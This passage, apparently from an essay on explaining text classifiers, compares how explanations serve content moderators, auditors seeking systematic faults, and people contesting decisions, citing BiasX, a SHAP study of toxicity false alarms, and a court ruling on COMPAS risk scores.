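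*BiasX* (2023), a study of toxic content moderation, can distinguish the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its quality, as a trial with professionals would also have to do. Some participants see no explanation or only the name of the targeted group, while others see a fuller explanation written by experts or by GPT-3.5. But these explanations describe the prejudice that a post implies, not how a classifier reached its label, so they could help a moderator even if they were unrelated to the classifier's decision.

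Auditors and developers need something different, because they look for faults that affect many texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP scores to trace some of a toxicity classifier's false alarms to single swear words or political terms in comments that were not toxic in context. A developer could respond by collecting more harmless comments with those words. Helping people find such faults faster is a different purpose from helping them label one comment correctly, and the best explanation for each may differ. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran separate tests with people for revealing a network's behaviour, justifying its predictions and investigating uncertain ones. The explanation methods had different strengths in the three tests.

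When the law requires reasons for a decision, those reasons may be for the person affected. Someone whose post a platform removes needs to know the actual grounds to contest them, even if the explanation did not make the moderator more accurate. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would lead that person to argue against grounds that played no part in the decision. Courts may also restrict how officials use a prediction. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges must know the limitations of risk scores such as COMPAS and should not use them to set the severity of a sentence. The accuracy of people's answers in an experiment does not measure whether an explanation meets either requirement.
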